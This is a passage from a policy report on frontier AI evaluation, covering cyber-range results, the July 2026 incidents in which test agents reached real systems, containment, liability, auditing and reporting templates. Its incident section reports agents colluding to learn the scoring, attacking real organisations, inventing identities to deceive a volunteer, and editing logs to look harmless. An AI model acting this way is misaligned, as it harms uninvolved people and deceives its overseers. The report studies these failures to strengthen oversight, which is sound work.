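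The German consultation on this draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). If the national bodies respond positively, the standard can skip its final vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments would then have to wait for the next version, so the first published version could contain faults that reviewers had already found. Once published, the standard would still carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission accepted it.

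Much of this is familiar to any company certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. The table compares ordinary security practice with the additions for AI, most of which come from ETSI's standard.

| Subject | Already familiar | New for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | An inventory with version control | Digital fingerprints that let customers check that model components are genuine |
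| Data | Control over who has access | A record of where and when the developer obtained public training data, in case someone had poisoned it |
| Suppliers | Checks on outside software | New evaluations of any released model that a company plans to use |
| Changes | Security updates | A log of changes to system prompts, and new tests after a major update |
| Testing | Attempts to break into the network | Tests for poisoning, misleading inputs and leaks of training data |

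A company can reuse its existing certificate for much of the middle column if the certificate covers the right systems. A certificate that covers only a developer's offices is no evidence that the computers storing the developer's model weights are secure. Meeting the EU draft would not show this either, because the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

All four documents are mainly about protecting AI systems, their users and their data from attack. They contain much less about protecting everyone else from an AI system during a test.

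### What AISI's simulated attacks measure

In a test of dangerous capability, the model is the attacker. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses. The best-known is The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which the model must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the steps, so testers can measure progress even when an attack fails.

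According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table's May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and its December results from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

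| Results published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
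| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance, because each version had only ten attempts. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before. Both versions had the same public name, so a government that received only the name wouldn't know which result applied to the model it was considering.

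The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company because it has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. A failure can be just as hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

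The token budget also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. An attacker who can pay for more tokens might therefore get further with the model than AISI did.

Zero Energy addresses some of these weaknesses. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Its computers have automated protection, and it has no planted route for the attacker. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

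The network still had no human defenders or cloud services, and AISI had turned off some protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

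Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The apparent conflict with AISI's result may arise because a network can be hardened without having every defence. To compare such results, evaluators need to list each target's defences, because "hardened" doesn't specify which ones are present.

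### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people or companies during tests run by three organisations. The first known attack that month, on 11–13 July, was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

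On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI plans an independent review with METR.

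AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also off, because AISI wanted to measure the models' full ability. Some instructions wrongly led agents to think they couldn't solve the task by the intended route. But these instructions don't fully explain the attacks, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

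The incident shows that Mythos 5 can attack outsiders, but gives little idea of how common this would be elsewhere. Attacks occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

### What a containment standard would require

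Containment would start with **isolation**. A test should have no internet access unless the evaluator can justify it, and then only to the services the task needs. AISI now treats access this way and says evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Agents also need to be separated from one another, since they cooperated at both OpenAI and AISI. Existing standards cover only part of this. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, partly to protect training data, but an environment that keeps outsiders from the data may still let an agent connect to outside systems.

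The evaluator should also check that the model can solve the task by the intended route. This check belongs in a containment standard as well as in a measurement guide, because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to try other routes, which may lead outside the test environment.

Evaluators need complete logs to reconstruct an incident and live monitoring to prevent one. In AISI's incident, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual outgoing data until 28 July. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. The agent must not be able to change the logs. In the AISI incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

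**A stop procedure** should list who can end a test and what they must switch off. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. A standard could require evaluators to run a practice incident and measure both the time from an agent's first unauthorised action to an alert and the time from the alert to a complete stop. An evaluator that took three days to notice a problem and an hour to stop it would know to improve its detection.

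**Notice** should reach the people and companies that an agent contacted, in words they can act on. AISI informed the software platform GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and tell affected users. ETSI's standard recommends that developers support "affected entities" after a cyber incident, but it suggests agreeing the process in contracts with users, and a volunteer whom an agent tries to deceive has no such contract. Other testers also need a warning. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack by 20 July, five days before the activity at AISI began. Duties to inform governments raise separate confidentiality questions.

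Liability should be settled before the test begins, because several organisations may have contributed to any harm. The evaluator chose the task and the internet settings, while the developer supplied the model and may have switched off its filters. Making the evaluator pay for all damage would encourage careful isolation and spare victims a dispute over fault. But it could drive small independent testers out of the market and leave developers to test themselves. A fairer contract would make the evaluator responsible for containment failures and the developer responsible for dangerous behaviour that it knew about but didn't disclose. Victims should be able to claim from either party, leaving the two to divide the cost between them.

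### Whose law applies

If an institute in London tests an American model on a server in Ireland, and the model damages a clinic's records in Kenya, all four countries could have a reason to investigate.

Criminal law is poorly suited to this incident. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can both apply across borders, but their main hacking offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and the institute intended the model to attack a simulation, not a clinic. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff saw the attack and let it continue.

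A claim for compensation doesn't always require intent. American courts use different tests in different states to decide which country's law applies, but EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, and Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU. The London institute could therefore owe compensation under Kenyan law even though it had followed every British rule. The clinic would still need a court willing to hear the case and a way to enforce the judgment. If the institute is part of a government, it may also be able to claim state immunity in a foreign court.

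Institutes could settle some of this in advance by agreeing that the country hosting the test must stop it and preserve the logs, and that the law where the victim suffered the damage determines compensation. A government institute could also agree not to claim immunity for harm from its tests. Such an agreement would bind only its signatories, and evaluators can't predict which country an uncontained agent will reach.

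### Restricting tests or making them more realistic

The people whom agents contacted in July had not agreed to take part in a test, which is a strong reason to restrict agents' access to the outside world. Those people's caution prevented worse harm, but AISI concedes that agents came close to succeeding in several cases. A more persuasive agent might have succeeded. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so a lot of useful testing doesn't need open internet access.

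Evaluators also have good reasons to want more realistic tests. Ghanem (2025) argued in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that traditional hacking exercises were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Zero Energy was more complex but still had no human defenders, so nobody knows whether Astra could have evaded them. Closed tests also make it easier for a model to recognise that its targets are fake. If tests were so restricted that they missed dangerous behaviour, customers would discover it first.

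A test can be realistic without putting strangers at risk. Evaluators could build copies of websites and software libraries, with paid staff playing the people an agent might try to deceive. They could also attack real systems whose owners have agreed, as AISI did with its staging copy. These tests cost more, and a copied internet will never contain everything on the real one. Shared ranges are therefore attractive for smaller institutes, though each would still have to secure its own connection to them.

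Some questions, such as whether a model can find and use new information during an attack, may still require a live connection. For those tests, a person should approve each type of outside contact in advance, and software should block everything else. This would reduce realism a little, since real attackers have no such restrictions, but it would be a reasonable trade-off to avoid involving people who never agreed to the test.

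## Who may test, and who checks the testers

Two developers and a government institute ran the tests that reached real systems in July 2026, so neither technical skill nor public ownership guarantees that a tester will be careful. A government that relies on someone else's test needs to know who ran it, what the testers could see, and who would notice their mistakes.

### Four kinds of evaluator

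| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Funding | Legal powers | Use of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | None | Its own revenue | Decides on release, within the law | Release decisions and reports to regulators |
| National AI institute | What the developer agrees to | Separate from the company, but part of a government with its own aims | Taxes | None over developers in the UK or US | Advice to developers and ministers, and some published reports |
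| Private auditor | Records and staff, but perhaps not the model | A separate firm that the developer chooses | Fees from the developer | In Illinois from 2028, a right to the materials it needs | A compliance report, which the developer publishes with redactions |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | A separate employer, but present by invitation | Donors, in METR's case | Only what its contract gives it | Published assessments with limited redactions |

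The developer knows its own model best. It can test throughout training and ask the people who built the model to explain odd results. But it may lose money if a bad result delays a release. A national AI institute doesn't have that problem, and it can use classified knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work, that a company may not be allowed to hold. But the institute's government may still want a domestic company to do well.

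Private auditors mostly check whether a company follows the law and its own rules. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for an outside employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. His comparison leaves out that a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while an embedded evaluator from a non-profit can only publish what it finds.

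### How access limits what a report can claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. The table shows what the evaluator might learn as the developer grants more access.

| Access | What the evaluator learns | What the report can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public interface | All 200 attempts fail, mostly because the model refuses | Users who try these methods will rarely succeed |
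| A version without safeguards | The model breaks in on three of ten attempts | The model has the ability, so a lot depends on the safeguards |
| Internal records | The developer's own team succeeded on six of ten attempts with a larger budget | Three in ten understates what the model can do |
| Staff and internal tools | Engineers trained the model further after the test, and already use it with few controls | The result may not apply to the version on sale, and the company itself is exposed |

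An evaluator who tested a model only through its public interface could write an honest, reassuring report that would not help a government worried about someone stealing the weights. If the 200 attempts were independent and all failed, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. That limit would apply only to the methods the evaluator tried, on a version of the model with its safeguards working.

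Testers need access to a company's records and staff to reach some conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without the company's permission, but it didn't think they could make those deployments highly robust. METR couldn't have learned this by querying a public chatbot, because the answer depends on which permissions the agents have and how closely staff watch them.

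Deep access also makes the evaluator a target. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A thief with access to a model without safeguards could do much more harm, so evaluators with that access need security that matches that risk.

### The American and British testing agreements

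In August 2024 the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research and safety feedback to the companies. Later that year, the American and British institutes used such access to jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute now has agreements with five developers.

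Britain also has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025. They cover public services and investment as well as cooperation with the AI Security Institute (AISI), and they are not legally binding.

Voluntary access can be deep, as when AISI tested models with the developers' cyber filters off. But a developer that gives access to one model can refuse access to the next, and the reports from September 2026 suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would do so. AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so it can still test at least some of OpenAI's newer models.

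### The accreditation chain

A regulator usually can't inspect every tester itself, so in many industries an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent. The laboratory or certifier then checks the company. For example, Schellman, an audit firm that ANAB accredits, issued Anthropic an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Other countries may or may not accept a body's accreditation.

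Accreditation covers a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to test radios has no accredited competence in testing AI models. The standard matters as well:

| Standard | Who must meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Impartiality, competent staff, validated methods, estimates of measurement uncertainty, and checks on results, including comparisons with other laboratories |
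| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Impartiality, no consultancy for clients, and a certification decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who understand AI, and enough time for the audit, on top of the general rules for certifying management systems |

Of these standards, only ISO/IEC 42006 is specific to AI, and it concerns organisations rather than models. An audit of an organisation's processes can miss errors in its tests. In the mathematics test that the American and Singaporean institutes ran in 2024, technical mistakes lowered Singapore's score. An auditor could have confirmed that both teams had trained staff, written procedures and complete records, but that would not have revealed the mistakes. The institutes found them by comparing results between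 laboratories, as ISO/IEC 17025 expects.

A good testing laboratory could fail in the opposite way, measuring a model's hacking ability precisely but never learning that the developer's managers ignore such results. A regulator that cares about both problems needs expertise in testing models and in auditing management, though one firm could employ people with each.

ISO/IEC 17025 is harder to apply to frontier models than to most products. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead. Nobody has a reference model whose maximum hacking ability is known, so several laboratories could agree on a model's ability and all underestimate it. The tests also change every few months. Accreditation bodies can partly accommodate these changes by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within a field without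 reapplying each time.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's. Developers above both thresholds must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

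The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

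The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act gives the state no explicit right to the full report. This is a weakness because the developer chooses the redactions, and officials may be unable to tell whether it has hidden anything important. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty under the Act at $3 million.

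The audit checks whether the developer meets the Act's requirements, the most important of which is to write a safety framework and follow it. The auditor should catch a developer that promised ten attempts at each hacking task and ran only two, but would have no clear ground for objecting that two is too few if the developer had promised only two.

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list the standards they apply and any accreditation they hold, keep their evidence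 for ten years, and avoid judging their own work. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the access they had.

California will register auditors without accrediting them. It will publish what they say about themselves, state that it doesn't endorse them, and investigate complaints. It can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but by then companies may have relied on several bad audits.

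SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The state can suspend or remove an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

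A developer might still want an audit the law doesn't require, because under SB 813 a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the model. The audit isn't conclusive, so it doesn't guarantee the developer immunity. Both laws may also lead to compulsory audits. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

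Testers in Singapore's accreditation programme examine particular applications, such as recruitment tools. Their work is closer to laboratory work than an Illinois audit is, but a firm that can find bias in a recruitment tool may not know how to test a model's ability to attack a power grid.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

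Anthropic began giving a METR team access a month later, as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

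METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A set of favourable reports from the bottom tier warrants some caution, because readers can't know whether Anthropic blocked others.

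METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had published similar reviews in March and May, before the team moved in, so the later ones aren't clear evidence of what embedding adds. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's account of 22 October. The exercise was useful, but less permanent than what Altman had promised.

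*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation. Until Congress acts, the arrangement depends on each company's goodwill, as does the promise of outside auditors in the White House Accord.

### Objections to these arrangements

Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract. The bans in Illinois on shared financial interests and results-based fees help, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. Conflicts can also come from an auditor's other business. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that private companies that both curate data for AI and evaluate models may have financial reasons to favour some models, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. An auditor may also hope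 for a job with the client. An early version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking one for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans it only while the individual is working on the audit.

A better solution is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories reduced their pollution. A government could copy this by assigning auditors to frontier developers and funding the audits through a levy on those developers, though it would have a much smaller pool of auditors than Gujarat had.

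That shortage is a problem in itself. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's staff could spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Six people can't vouch for the whole company, but small teams can still find serious faults if they choose their questions well. Two people found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI in three weeks. Small teams' reports should list what they didn't examine.

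More money will help testers meet demand, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Demand is also limited under the Illinois law, because few companies are large enough to need an audit. But relying on one organisation for so much of the work is risky. METR has reviewed Anthropic, tested OpenAI's monitoring and agreed to help review AISI's incident, so a problem that METR tends to miss could go undetected at all three.

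While AB 1405 was still a bill, Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, said that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a register would encourage poor audits, according to Citizen Portal. The final law postpones registration until 2029, which gives standards bodies some time. But auditors and regulators also learn what a good standard should contain by doing audits, so waiting for complete standards could take a long time.

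Another criticism, largely true of the Illinois and California laws, is that these audits examine paperwork rather than models. The audits are still worthwhile, because a developer that skips its own tests is dangerous however good its policy looks. The simplest improvement would be for the auditor to choose a few of the developer's evaluations and pay a competent laboratory to repeat them. If the developer reported three successful attacks in ten and the laboratory got eight, the auditor would have good reason to examine the developer's methods more closely.

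The hardest problem for national institutes is that companies can refuse them access. A legal right to test would solve only part of it. A developer that resents an inspection can provide the minimum and leave evaluators to work out why a tool keeps failing, whereas a willing one will have its engineers help. The cooperation AISI has had might therefore be more useful than grudging compliance, but a developer has the strongest reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

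The EU has a legal fallback in the AI Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model when documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing and fine a provider that refuses. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has called for stronger rules in the United States, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models. Britain could adopt a more modest rule that guarantees AISI a version of a model without safeguards for a fixed period before release, and leaves access to staff and internal records to negotiation.

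## Common templates for test evidence

After a competent evaluator tests a model, officials in several jurisdictions may want the result, and they may use different forms to request it. A developer that fills in every form from scratch wastes time and may contradict itself. For example, if it corrects a success rate on the EU's form but forgets to correct it on California's, the two regulators will have different figures for the same test.

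A common template has a core and a set of annexes. The evaluator fills in the core once, with facts that are the same for every reader, such as which version of the model was tested and how many attacks succeeded. A short annex for each jurisdiction then answers questions specific to its law, such as why the remaining risk is acceptable under the EU's Code of Practice. No government has to change its rules to use the template, and a strict regulator and a lenient one can reach opposite decisions from the same core.

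### How drug regulators share a dossier

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States, the EU and Japan had to arrange the same studies into three different dossiers. In November 2000 the three regions agreed on the Common Technical Document through the International Conference on Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and manufacturers. The EU and Japan made the format compulsory in July 2003. A dossier has five modules:

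| Module | Contents | Who sets the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, proposed labels and other local papers | Each region |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence | All regions together |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and checks its quality | All regions together |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | All regions together |
| 5 | Studies in people | All regions together |

The agreement covers how a company arranges its evidence. It doesn't specify which studies a particular drug needs or how good the results have to be. In June 2021 the American regulator approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Six months later the EU's expert committee, working from the results of the same two main trials, recommended refusing it.

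Even the common modules can vary somewhat with local rules. American law requires analyses that pool safety data from all of a drug's studies, so companies usually add these to module 5 of their American applications.

AI regulators can copy the layout of the drug dossier more easily than the conditions that made it work. Drug regulators spent a decade agreeing on how to run many of the studies in the dossier before they agreed on the dossier itself, so a toxicity study meant much the same thing in Tokyo as in Washington. The national AI institutes have detailed joint guidance only for automated tests. Test evidence for an AI model can also go out of date faster, because a developer can change the model's filters overnight, while a tablet stays the same for years.

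### What the existing forms ask for

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, which Howell and Ifayemi wrote for the Partnership on AI in 2024, compared eight American, British, European and multilateral frameworks. All of them stressed documentation, but they gave too little detail about what the documents should look like to conflict much yet. Howell and Ifayemi expected conflicts to appear as the EU and the G7 filled in the details. They wanted governments to agree first on which models to cover, then on the form and content of the documents, and to aim for good practice instead of the minimum everyone would accept.

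The details are now available. The EU published its Code in July 2025, the first reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework appeared the same year, and California's reporting duties began in January 2026. President Trump revoked one of the eight frameworks, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. The new forms seldom contradict each other, but one describes a model's risks, another describes what went into the model, and a third describes the company that built it.

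| Fact about a test | EU Model Report | EU Model Documentation Form | Hiroshima framework | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every version on sale or in use, and how they differ | A unique name, public versions and proof of authenticity | No field for a single model | The model, its uses and its restrictions |
| Safeguards | A comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | None | General practices | A summary of measures to reduce risk |
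| Threat model | How each risk could lead to harm | None | How the company defines severe risks | A summary of the risk assessment |
| Protocol and elicitation | Tasks, scoring and elicitation methods | None | Tick-boxes for types of testing | No set detail |
| Result | All relevant results, with samples | None | Whether the company publishes summaries | A summary |
| Evaluator and access | What access each team had, and why the company chose an outside evaluator | None | Whether outsiders or national AI institutes took part | The role of outside evaluators |
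| Limits | What would overturn the company's judgement | Restricted uses | Caveats that the company considers before release | No set detail |

The EU's Safety and Security Model Report is by far the most detailed template. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the Code, reproduces its requirements. For each relevant evaluation, a company must provide at least five random samples of what testers gave the model and what it did, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to see whether an attack failed because the model refused, because it lacked the skill, or because the testing software crashed.

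The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months and include a log of changes. The company may refer to information it has already sent the AI Office in another report, so the Code leaves some room for a shared core.

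The AI Office's copy must be complete except where national security law requires redactions. For example, if the American government classified the results of its own cyber test of Astra, OpenAI might have to leave them out of the European report.

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* covers all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, and has no field for evaluation results. It is useful because it gives different recipients the same fact at different levels of precision. For example, the AI Office can get a model's number of parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion.

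Anyone designing a template for several countries would need to choose those levels with care. The form gives national authorities a model's training compute only to the nearest order of magnitude. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, depending on how the company rounds. A Californian official couldn't tell from that figure whether the model was above the state's threshold of 10²⁶.

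The G7's form is a questionnaire about an organisation's practices, run by the OECD. Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* says that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, whereas only 25 had published reports in the first year. The new version has more closed questions, partly to attract small companies.

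Closed questions make answers easier to compare but can hide important exceptions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a checklist of security measures for testing, including isolated environments and limits on internet access. An organisation that isolated nearly all its tests could tick both boxes even if one agent had unrestricted internet access. Howell and Ifayemi had also hoped that the G7 would add more detail about thresholds. In the new questionnaire, each company explains how it defines its own thresholds, so the answers record the differences described earlier but don't reduce them.

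California's public report on a model must cover its intended uses and restrictions, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The paper says this applies to every frontier developer, but the statute requires only large developers to include the risk assessments. New York's law will require much the same report. Neither state requires developers to report the number of attempts, the elicitation method or the margin of error, so a developer could comply with a paragraph that gives foreign evaluators too little detail to check its results.

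### What an evidence record should contain

An evidence record would supply the detail that most of these forms lack. The best starting point for one is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute. It recommends that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and limits, and any conflicts of interest.

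The table turns that advice into nine fields and fills them in for an invented model called Heron.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of the weights; tested 4–8 May 2027 |
| Safeguards | One test with all filters off, and one with the filters that customers will get |
| Threat model | A criminal with basic training attacks a medium-sized hospital from outside its network |
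| Protocol | 40 separately designed practice networks, one attempt on each; success means opening a planted patient file |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for five days; standard hacking tools; 50 million tokens per attempt; settings tuned on 12 other networks |
| Result | Filters off: 12 of 40, or 30% (95% interval 18–45%). Filters on: 2 of 40, or 5% (1–17%) |
| Evaluator | A private laboratory; the developer paid a fixed fee, equal to 4% of the laboratory's annual income |
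| Access | A version without filters, but no training records or internal test results |
| Limits | No human defenders; the model was still making progress at the token limit; three transcripts mention a possible test |

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, and the record should also include the method used to calculate it. The simple formula used earlier for London and Tokyo works well for large tests, but for Heron's two successes in 40 it would give a range of −2% to 12%. The ranges in the table come from Wilson's method, which works better for small tests and can't give a negative rate.

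The safeguards field needs to include both results because a hospital worried about Heron's customers should look at the 5%, while a government worried about stolen weights should look at the 30%.

### Sending one test to five regimes

Suppose Heron's developer must report the test to the EU, California, New York and South Korea, and has agreed to share it with Britain's AISI. All five receive the facts they need from the same core. Their annexes might look like this:

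| Recipient | Main questions in the annex |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Why is the remaining systemic risk acceptable, and what would change that? |
| California | Does the result affect the risk of a catastrophe as state law defines it, and what can the public see? |
| New York | Almost the same questions, with references to its own law |
| South Korea | How will the developer reduce the risk throughout the model's life? |
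| UK AISI | What may the institute have so that it can repeat the test? |

If *n* regimes each ask for *f* fields, and *c* of those fields are common to all of them, a shared core reduces the number of entries from

n × f to c + n × (f − c).

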